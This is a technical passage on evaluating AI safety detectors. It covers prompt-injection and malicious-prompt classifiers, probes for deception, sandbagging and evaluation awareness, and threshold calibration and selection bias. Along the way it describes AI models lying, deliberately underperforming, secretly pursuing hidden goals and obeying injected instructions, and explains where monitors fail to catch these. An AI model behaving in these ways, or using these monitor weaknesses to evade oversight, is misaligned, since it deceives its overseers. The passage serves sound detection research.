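*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the method, already common in research on other classifiers, to detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin pooled 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, injected instructions and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two of the password datasets because they have the same system prompt, leaving 17 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless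 ones, and six both.

With the sizes and proportions that Fomin lists, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.974 for a detector that uses only the dataset each prompt came from. The AUROC is so high because the two prompts come from different datasets in 98% of the pool's positive-negative pairs. A detector could therefore do very well on this pool even if it could barely tell an attack from a harmless prompt of the same kind.

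Fomin's main detector was a linear probe on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's message. He first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into fifths and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. He then repeated the test leaving out one dataset at a time, and did the same for three other models.

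| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap. The Llama probe puts 4 in every 1,000 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 88 under leave-one-dataset-out.

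Official test splits were no better than cross-validation at revealing the problem. Six of the datasets come with an official test split, and the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on these splits because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. The next table compares accuracy on those splits with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Malicious | Official test split | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
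|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's official split has only 116 prompts, so sampling could explain the smallest gaps, but the large ones are far too big for that.

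The results also vary widely between datasets, which an average doesn't show. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of requests for harmful content, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Scores on several harmless datasets stayed near 100% under both kinds of test, which makes the overall gap look smaller. Nobody could have predicted the result on a particular new source from the cross-validated score.

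The pooled AUROC of 0.912 may be slightly too low. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain a single class, so AUROC can't be calculated for them separately, and Fomin had to pool the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, pooling puts some pairs in the wrong order even when both probes rank their own examples well. Some of the 8.4 points could come from these differences in scale.

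Differences in scale also matter in deployment, where a detector needs one threshold. The best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. At the default of 0.5, F1 over the whole pool was 0.793, compared with 0.64 for flagging everything. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found the same problem in three released text classifiers. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed on others. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, and one classifier flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables.

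A detector can rank attacks above harmless documents and still miss most of them at a fixed threshold. Biswas used a language model as a judge, which had an AUROC of 0.909 on documents with hidden instructions to change the form of the output, such as by translating it. But its scores were much lower on these documents than on the original dataset, so the fixed threshold missed 80.5% of the attacks.

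### What the gap consists of

Fomin measured how recognisable the datasets are by training a classifier to identify which one a prompt came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time when its inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw final-layer activations that the main probe uses. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The raw activations therefore contain the information the probe would need to use the source, but this does not prove that it does so.

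The gap in accuracy between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out does not come only from datasets with a single class. Fomin also measured it on datasets that contain both classes, where recognising the dataset does not reveal the label. Without BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the gap averaged 12.5 points across the other five and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2.

A probe can also learn regularities that hold only inside one mixed dataset, such as a phrase that its malicious prompts share. One feature in Fomin's analysis was much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so it looked like a real sign of an attack. When he refitted the probe without the Jayavibhav dataset, the feature kept only 3% of its weight, which shows that its usefulness had depended almost entirely on that dataset.

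Fomin then tried seven ways to make the detector rely less on the source. The changes below are in points of leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, averaged over all prompts.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector if a second classifier can guess the dataset from its internal features | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
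| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the classes, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set 22 source-dependent features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of them comes close to removing the gap. The effect of the first varied widely between runs, and Fomin does not rule out that better settings exist.

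The second remedy, removing the directions that identify a dataset, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points, so the loss came from removing those particular directions. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay within those directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore helps to identify an attack, and a builder can't remove it without harming detection.

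Despite this, Fomin declines to say that shortcuts cause the gap. He labelled 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features as shortcuts because each lost at least half its weight when one of the datasets was left out. But deleting those 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, since other features compensated for them.

The drop on Mosscap may also partly reflect a lack of relevant training examples. Mosscap and the small dataset merged into it are the pool's only collections of password-extraction attempts, so leaving them out removes that type of attack from training. Even a probe that used no shortcuts could do badly on a type of attack missing from its training data. The results show how far the cross-validated score overstates performance on new sources, but not how much of the difference comes from shortcuts and how much from missing examples.

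### Deception probes on one another's data

Probes for deception can lose far more than 8 points when the dataset changes. Kumar trained probes on three datasets, each with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, and tested every probe on all three. One dataset has factual questions that a system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or falsely, one has characters who deceive in roleplay, and one has answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. These are the AUROC values for Gemma 3 27B:

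| Trained on | False answers | Roleplay | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Kumar ran the same test on three smaller Gemma models. The 24 cross-dataset values for the four models average 0.52, and 11 of them are below 0.5. To test whether the probes failed because they used the layer that best suited their own dataset, he retrained them at the best layer for the test dataset. Average AUROC fell by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model.

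Forum posts by one author in 2026 report a similar result on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The data came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and consists of roleplay dialogues, conversations about insider trading, and multiple-choice questions on which the model either tried or deliberately underperformed. Apollo's own probes had scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model. On unseen examples from the training dataset, average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. In 30 cross-dataset tests, the average was 0.468.

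The probes trained on roleplay did worst on the sandbagging questions, with AUROC values from 0.157 to 0.273. All five usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, as in the interviews of the worked case. Multiplying the scores by −1 would raise AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84. But someone has to label examples from a new dataset to know whether it needs this correction.

This evidence is limited, partly because the author ran the small models on replies from Apollo's 70B model instead of having them write their own. The activations therefore come from a small model processing another model's lies, and may differ from its activations when it lies itself. A preliminary check on roleplay data also fell just short of the author's preset minimum AUROC of 0.94, at 0.9365. The tests do not show that Apollo's probe on the larger model would fail in the same way.

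In a follow-up, the same author examined how the probe combines the tokens of a reply. The original probes averaged activations over the whole reply, so a long passage of reasoning could outweigh the answer. The author compared this with averaging over only the last four tokens, using 912 sandbagging replies and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The author also replaced each reply with a fixed sentence stating the selected answer.

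| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original replies, the reversed ranking disappears if the probe uses only the last four tokens. The fixed sentence raises AUROC by 0.207 with one way of averaging and lowers it by 0.192 with the other. The difference between these two changes is 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The result of a transfer test can therefore depend heavily on a processing choice that many reports would mention only briefly.

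The experiment does not identify the cause of the reversal. The fixed sentence removes the reasoning along with the formatting, and the confirmatory test covers only one model. Source identity may also affect scores within the sandbagging data, which mixes questions from several question banks. Predicting the label from the question bank alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. This could help explain why probes trained and tested on this dataset scored 0.99 or more in every model, including the smallest.

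Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, got a milder result from the same data. They also trained a probe on Apollo's roleplay data and averaged over the whole reply. On sandbagging, their probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.606, while the forum author's probe for the same model had scored 0.157. On two versions of the insider-trading data, theirs scored 0.706 and 0.874. They took activations from layer 15, near the middle of the model, because earlier work had found the best transfer there. The forum author had used a layer about a quarter of the way through. Both studies found poor transfer to sandbagging, but only the forum author's found a reversal, so the reversal isn't a fixed property of the two datasets.

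Yoo and Skapars also showed that the activations contain the missing information. Probes trained directly on the three target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the roleplay data varies most, and searched for components that transferred. A roleplay-trained probe restricted to 8 to 15 of these components came close to the target-trained probes, but the search needed labels from the target data. When a language model picked components from descriptions alone, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

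Testing on a different topic is not enough if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes trained on one subject, such as geography, and tested on another, such as science, reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. Every lie followed the same roleplay template and every honest example was a short, direct question, so a probe that only recognised the template would also have scored 1.000.

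### Probes for evaluation awareness

Source and label have also been confounded in research on whether models represent that they are being tested. Researchers typically train a probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, and treat its success as a sign of evaluation awareness. But benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, that user requests lack, so the probe may be detecting the layout instead.

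Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with a 2×2 design. Context is whether the text comes from a test or from someone using a model, and format is whether it is benchmark-style or casual. Two of the four combinations, benchmark questions and requests that people had sent to a chatbot, are easy to find. For the third, she used another model to rewrite the user requests as benchmark-style questions. For the fourth, she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which are test material in a casual format.

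Length could also have revealed the label, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests 113. Devbunova therefore selected requests whose lengths matched those of the questions, which left 1,076 of each. She trained one probe in the standard way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests, and another on all four combinations. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation.

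| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual evaluation prompts | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe follows the format in every row. Further rewrites that gave user requests an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe responds to the template and not to formal language. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included an answer, which partly hid the effect of the format. The probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

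The second probe's good results are weaker evidence that it detects context, because Devbunova tested it on a random 20% of the data from the same four sources used to train it. Within the casual format, every evaluation prompt came from one dialogue dataset and every user request from another source. Within the benchmark format, another model had written all the deployment prompts. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the four sources, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Ruling this out would require testing on new sources for each combination of format and context. The study also covers only linear probes on one model.

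In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four-way data to test models instead of probes. They asked 32 open models to judge whether a prompt was an evaluation, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts, where format and context go together, but only 0.491 on the controlled data.

Nayan and colleagues also found probes that did not depend on exact wording. They trained the probes on questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight, then tested them on reworded versions of unseen questions. AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the models' own answers became much less accurate. Since the reworded questions still came from one dataset, this test is weaker evidence about how probes perform on new sources than Devbunova's format-transfer test.

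### Training data that hides the source

Poor transfer can be avoided. For their deception probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data and tried to keep anything except deception from predicting the label. They balanced the labels, controlled for length and number of messages, and used at most 8,000 transcripts from any family. Where a model had written the deceptive replies itself, they added examples with text from elsewhere so that the text's origin would not reveal the label.

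In most of the transcripts, the user also follows an honest or deceptive answer with a question like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". A "No" is honest after a deceptive answer but a lie after an honest one, so the probe has to use the earlier answer as well as the final reply to determine the label.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, none of them in the training data, in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal. The training data alone can't explain this result, since the monitored model had 397 billion parameters and the probe was much more complex than a linear one, but performance did improve as the researchers trained on more of the data. Kumar's results also suggest that the training data helps. His simple linear probes, trained on varied styles, had an average AUROC of 0.979 (4B model) and 0.983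 (27B model) on four styles that were not in their training data.

### Whether the test is too harsh or too mild

A team that screens tool outputs for a single email assistant might object that leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't match how its detector will be used. If the team can label outputs from that assistant and train on them, it needs to measure performance on new outputs of the same kind. Leaving the assistant's data out of training would make the detector look worse than it will be in use.

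Liu's comparison of prompt-injection detectors supports this point. He used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the ranking of detectors on one benchmark predicts their ranking on another. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, it was 0.01. PIGuard, which ranked first on BIPIA, had 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in its training data. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted the InjecAgent instructions in the tool outputs of a simulated customer-service agent, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on the instructions did not help when the surrounding text had an unfamiliar form. A detector trained on the right form may therefore do much better in use than a leave-one-dataset-out score suggests, and Liu recommends testing on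 the agent's own tool outputs.

This objection does not justify a random split of pooled single-class datasets. The email assistant will receive attacks and harmless messages through the same tools and in the same layout, so the source will no longer reveal the label. An in-source test is a good guide only if its positives and negatives also come from the same stream. A team with such data can split it by conversation and date instead of leaving out a dataset. Otherwise, leave-one-dataset-out is the better of the two tests, although the result still depends on which datasets are in the pool.

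The test may also be too mild, because datasets often share methods or text. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, and all of these duplicated prompts were harmless. Copies of prompts from a left-out dataset may therefore remain in the training data. A stricter version of the test leaves out every dataset in a category of attack. For the two datasets of harmful requests, this lowered the Llama probe's accuracy from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, it changed accuracy by at most one point, so the stricter version matters mainly where two datasets closely resemble each other.

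None of these tests includes an attacker who responds to the detector. The people who wrote the prompts in a public dataset were not trying to get past this probe, whereas a real attacker can keep rephrasing a prompt until the detector misses it. Fomin makes no claim about such attackers, and points to a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences. Liu calls his detection rates upper bounds for the same reason. This matters little for behaviours that involve no attacker, such as ordinary factual errors. For prompt injection, however, even a low leave-one-dataset-out score may be higher than the detector would achieve against someone trying to evade it.

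## Choosing settings on the test data

Suppose a builder trains 20 probes, each at a different layer of the same model, on one collection of conversations and tests them all on a second collection that shares no rows, templates or sources with the first. The builder then reports the F1 of the best probe. This score is too high on average because the builder used the test labels to choose the probe, even though no probe learned anything from the test examples. Choosing a threshold, a judge's prompt or a whole detector by its test score has the same effect, known as selection bias.

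### The best of twenty

A measured score is the true score plus an error that depends on which examples are in the test set. The typical size of this error is the standard error. For example, an accuracy of 0.80 measured on 100 examples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. A builder who measures several variants of a detector and picks the one with the highest score tends to pick one whose error is positive.

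Assume that the 20 variants are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of 20 independent standard normal values averages 1.87, so the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by an average of

1.87 × 0.04 = 0.075.

If all 20 variants have a true F1 of 0.70, the builder will report about 0.775 for the highest-scoring one. On fresh examples, that variant would average 0.70.

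In practice the errors are not independent, because the variants face the same test examples and tend to fail on the same ones. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of variant i can be written as

0.04 × (√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ),

where Z is common to all the variants and Zᵢ belongs to variant i alone. The common part moves all 20 scores together, so it has no influence on the choice, and it averages zero. Only the second part contributes to the excess, which therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

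| Variants compared | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

The excess is also smaller if some variants really are better than others. With two variants and independent errors, it averages 0.023 if they are equally good, 0.015 if one is better by 0.05, and 0.005 if one is better by 0.10.

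In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B from each of six training sets. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one dataset of questions about testing and deployment, and reported that same AUROC. The six reported values ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. If the 80 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest AUROC would exceed the true value by 2.4 standard errors on average. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the real excess is probably much smaller.

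Selection can't explain the main result, since the probe they went on to use scored 0.816, against 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length. Their comparison with random probes, which scored 0.517, is slightly unfair because the random probes used the layer already chosen for the trained probe. A baseline should get as many attempts as the detector, and the random probes would have scored higher if they too had been given the best of 80 layers.

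### Choosing on separate data

The remedy is to treat the choice of settings as part of training. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that a builder must choose the settings again each time the model is fitted to a new sample. With plenty of data, a validation split is enough. In the example above, the winner's validation score would still average 0.775, but the builder would report its test score, which would average 0.70.

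With little data, the builder can use nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds, keeping each group together.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other four for every candidate setting, again keeping groups together, and choose the best setting.
4. Refit the detector on all four folds with that setting, and score it on the fold set aside.
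5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and combine the results.

Nested cross-validation with 20 settings, five outer folds and five inner folds takes 500 fits to choose the settings and five more to score them. Running ordinary five-fold cross-validation once for each setting and reporting the best result takes only 100 fits, but it uses the same labels to choose the setting and to score it, even though each fit keeps its training and test rows apart.

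Each outer fold of nested cross-validation may lead to a different setting, so the result measures the whole procedure, including the choice of setting. The builder runs step 3 once more on all the data to get a detector to deploy.

Cawley and Talbot also show that heavy tuning can make a classifier worse. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points each from a known distribution, so they could calculate the true error of any classifier. On each dataset, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. That error kept falling on average, but the true error stopped falling after 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further adjustments fitted chance patterns in the 64 points. An error estimate that is right on average can therefore be a poor guide for choosing settings if it varies a lot from sample to sample.

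In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models that a system prompt had told to be honest or to lie. They chose each probe's layer, classifier type and other settings on a separate set of 3,000 samples, made with 20 system prompts. The roughly 5,000 test samples used 128 other system prompts and different trivia questions, although both sets of questions came from the same trivia collection.

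### Three ways to report a threshold

A threshold is also a setting, but unlike the 20 probes, neighbouring thresholds flag almost the same examples, so their errors are highly correlated. Taking the best F1 over all test thresholds usually adds little to the score when there are hundreds of positives, but it can add a lot when there are very few examples. Suppose a detector gives random scores to two lies and two honest replies. There are six equally likely orders of lies and honest replies, and the best F1 is 1 for one of these, 0.8 for two and 0.67 for three. The average is 0.77, which is 0.10 higher than the F1 from flagging every reply.

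A detector's best F1 measures what it could achieve with an ideal threshold. It doesn't predict what a team will get in practice, because the team has to choose a threshold without labels for the traffic the detector will run on.

Choosing one threshold per dataset can hide a much larger problem, which more test data would not reduce. Suppose a detector gives every lie in dataset A a score of 0.9 and every honest reply 0.6. In dataset B, it gives every lie 0.4 and every honest reply 0.1. Each dataset has 100 lies and 100 honest replies.

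| Threshold | F1 on A | F1 on B | F1 on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 for both | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 for both | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Reporting a separate threshold or AUROC for each dataset would make the detector look perfect. A team that has to use one threshold would get the results in one of the lower rows. Fomin's probe on malicious prompts had this problem.

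Goehausen and Sousa use a single threshold across all 16 datasets for Gate's headline result, and criticise other evaluations for tuning one per dataset. But when they compare Gate with a competitor, they adjust Gate's threshold on each dataset until its false positive rate matches the competitor's published rate, then compute Gate's score on the same rows. They acknowledge this, call it "double-dipping", citing Cawley and Talbot, and say that it slightly overstates Gate's results.

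Matching the false positive rates is reasonable, since a comparison at different rates would mean little, but it makes the result less reliable when a dataset has few harmless prompts. If there are 50 and the competitor's rate is 2%, the matched threshold must produce exactly one false alarm. It then lies between the two highest scores among the harmless prompts, so Gate's recall depends on those two prompts. A fairer comparison would set the threshold on half of each dataset and evaluate Gate on the other half.

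Goehausen and Sousa give two accounts of how they chose the threshold for their headline F1 of 97.4%. In one passage, they say they chose it on inner validation data, as in nested cross-validation. In their abstract and their description of the method, they say they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the predictions for the held-out folds, with false positives capped at 1%. They compute the headline F1 from those same predictions, so the second procedure would be a mild case of tuning on the test data.

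The effect is probably tiny with 12,111 examples. Five thresholds chosen on inner validation data instead, without the cap, ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 on the corresponding held-out folds stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Searching that range on the test data could therefore have raised F1 very little.

### Thresholds set by a false positive rate

A team can avoid tuning on test labels by calibrating the threshold on harmless text alone, which means scoring a sample of harmless examples and setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of them exceed it. The chosen false-alarm rate largely determines recall. When *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fraud detection for agents that spend money, refitted one detection pipeline to different target false-alarm rates, recall was 0.26 at 1%, 0.44 at both 5% and 10%, and 0.69 at 20%.

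Calibration takes more harmless examples than one might expect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a standard result to find the minimum. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The false positive rate on new text of the same kind can exceed α only if all m examples came from the lower-scoring 1 − α of such text. The chance of this is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it below 5%, the team needs

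m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

This gives 29 examples for a false positive rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. A lower threshold would catch more positives but needs more examples for the same guarantee. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, so he set no threshold for it, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

The false positive rate on held-out data varies even when that data is of the same kind as the calibration data. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a paper on detecting a hidden mark in a model's output, repeated the calibration on 20 random splits of one dataset. With a target of 5%, the false positive rates on the held-out parts ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%.

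The rate can change far more on a new kind of harmless text:

| Source | Threshold's false alarms on calibration or similar text | False alarms on new harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe Resemblance* | 0 of 192, for each of two models | 7.8% and 35.9% |
| *LLM Judges* | 2–4% | 44.2% |
| Gao | Budget of 10% | 18.7–20.0% |

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied guardrails that compare texts for similarity. Its new replies came from different request templates and source formats. The strict threshold failed to keep false alarms down, and for one model it also cut recall from 11 of 19 positives to 1 of 19.

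*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used a language model to grade clinical notes out of 10, and flagged any note graded below 10. Almost all the clean notes in the held-out data got a 10, but only 56% of real notes without an error did. Flagging only grades below 8 reduced false alarms to 5.2% and caught 32.2% of the errors. The study chose this cut-off by trying several on the same notes, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

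Gao's monitors read the activations of an agent in AgentDojo and predicted whether it would carry out an injected instruction. The monitor that used only the last token's activations had a false alarm rate of 18.7%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another version, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the injection at least once.

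Calibration must also count false alarms in the right unit. Gao measures the burden of reviewing false alarms per task, because one user's task can include several attempts, and his agent attempts each task ten times. If each safe attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten safe attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A threshold calibrated on single attempts would therefore be far too low for tasks.

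### The Apollo Research probes

A different mismatch of units affected one of the best-known results on deception probes. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the work at Apollo Research whose data the forum author and Yoo and Skapars later reused. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using one of two training sets. One consisted of replies in simple roleplay scenarios. The other paired the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and left out the end of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether it was true.

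Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC of at least 0.96 for their deception probe on all the test data, including the insider-trading and sandbagging cases. They set the threshold to give 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception, and reported that the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. They still judged the probes inadequate as a robust defence.

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the recall only by copying what appeared to be an error in the released code. The probe's score for a reply is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of the harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of all the tokens in those replies exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues computed the threshold over whole replies, recall on the roleplaying test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

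The two thresholds can differ. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 0.2, and two have five tokens each, with average scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The short replies supply 10 of the 9,810 tokens, or 0.1%, so the pooled threshold is below 0.2. At that threshold the detector flags at least 2% of harmless replies. Flagging only 1% requires a threshold of 0.8. A deceptive reply averaging 0.5 would count as caught under the first threshold but missed under the second.

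Pooling can also make the threshold too high, because single tokens usually vary more than averages. In the Apollo case it must have made the threshold too low, since the correction reduced recall. The released threshold would therefore have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. Cooney and colleagues do not say why, but they note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found recall very sensitive to small changes, such as the choice of layer.

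This is a calibration error, not tuning on test labels. The harmless chat was separate from the deception data, and no deceptive reply influenced the threshold. Separating the test set more strictly would not have exposed the error, but measuring the share of replies flagged in a second harmless sample could have. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged.

Cooney and colleagues give a corrected recall only for the roleplaying set, so the size of the effect on the other sets is unknown. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost*, Parrack found that the same kind of probe caught 97% of deceptive replies across five datasets, at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives. If that work reused the pooled threshold, the 97% figure needs the same correction.

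A calibrated threshold can still fail on another kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on models trained to lie: their own version of the Apollo probe and a new probe that uses the model's answer to "did you lie?". Both thresholds flagged 1% of ordinary chat, and both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. But median balanced accuracy was 0.65 for the new probe and 0.52 for the Apollo version, where guessing gives 0.50. The Apollo version still scored many lies higher than honest replies, but its threshold hardly separated them.

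### A reserved sample and an oracle

Choosing on the test data has its largest effect when the builder picks the best detector separately for each test set. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared such a choice with a legitimate one. They trained variants of the Apollo probe on Gemma 2 9B, using 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, some of which targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

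| How the probe was chosen | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best average on 150 reserved samples | 0.721 |
| Best on each test dataset | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues took the reserved samples from three of the ten datasets, 50 from each, and did not use them again for testing. The score of 0.721 is therefore free of selection bias, although it does not show how the choice would work on ten new sources. Their list of datasets gives only 54 samples for AI Liar, one of the three, and it is unclear whether the 50 reserved samples came out of those 54. If they did, the AI Liar score is based on only four samples.

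The last row is an oracle, a rule that needs the test labels to make its choice. Natarajan and colleagues call it an oracle and treat it as an upper bound, but their conclusion describes the improvement of 0.108 as one they achieved. Part of that improvement is selection bias. The rest reflects real differences between probes, which a team could use only if it knew which probe suited its data.

The sizes of the datasets help estimate how much of the improvement could be selection bias. The sandbagging set has 127 deceptive and 74 honest replies, so an AUROC of 0.657 has a standard error of about 0.04. The best of 16 equally good probes would look 0.07 better than it is if their errors were independent, and 0.05 better if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The improvement was 0.139, from 0.518 to 0.657. Selection bias might explain a third or a half of it, but probably not all.

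Natarajan and colleagues also checked whether the choice of probe was stable. They split each dataset in half, chose the best of 16 probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. On one dataset of lies about known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, the same probe came first in nine of ten splits. On another, where the model has to keep up such a lie, the rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so the rise from 0.565 to 0.727 is less reliable. They could have measured the bias directly by reporting the chosen probe's AUROC on the second half.

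A team can also choose a probe by its purpose, without any test labels. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception and used the probe designed for that kind. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three on eight. Matching a probe to a known kind of deception often helps, but not as reliably as the oracle results suggest.

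### Using one test set many times

A builder may test a detector, change a prompt based on the result, and test again. If the builder keeps each change that raises the score, 20 rounds can produce as much bias as choosing the best of 20 variants, or more, because each result can guide the next attempt.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 replies, half of them lies, and a builder makes 101 detectors that answer by coin toss. The best detector will be right on about 54% of the test replies. The builder can get a higher score using only the 101 accuracy figures, without seeing any test labels, by reversing the answers of every detector that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote. After the reversals, the detectors are right on 51.3% of the test replies on average, and the vote is right on about 60%. On new replies, the vote is right half the time.

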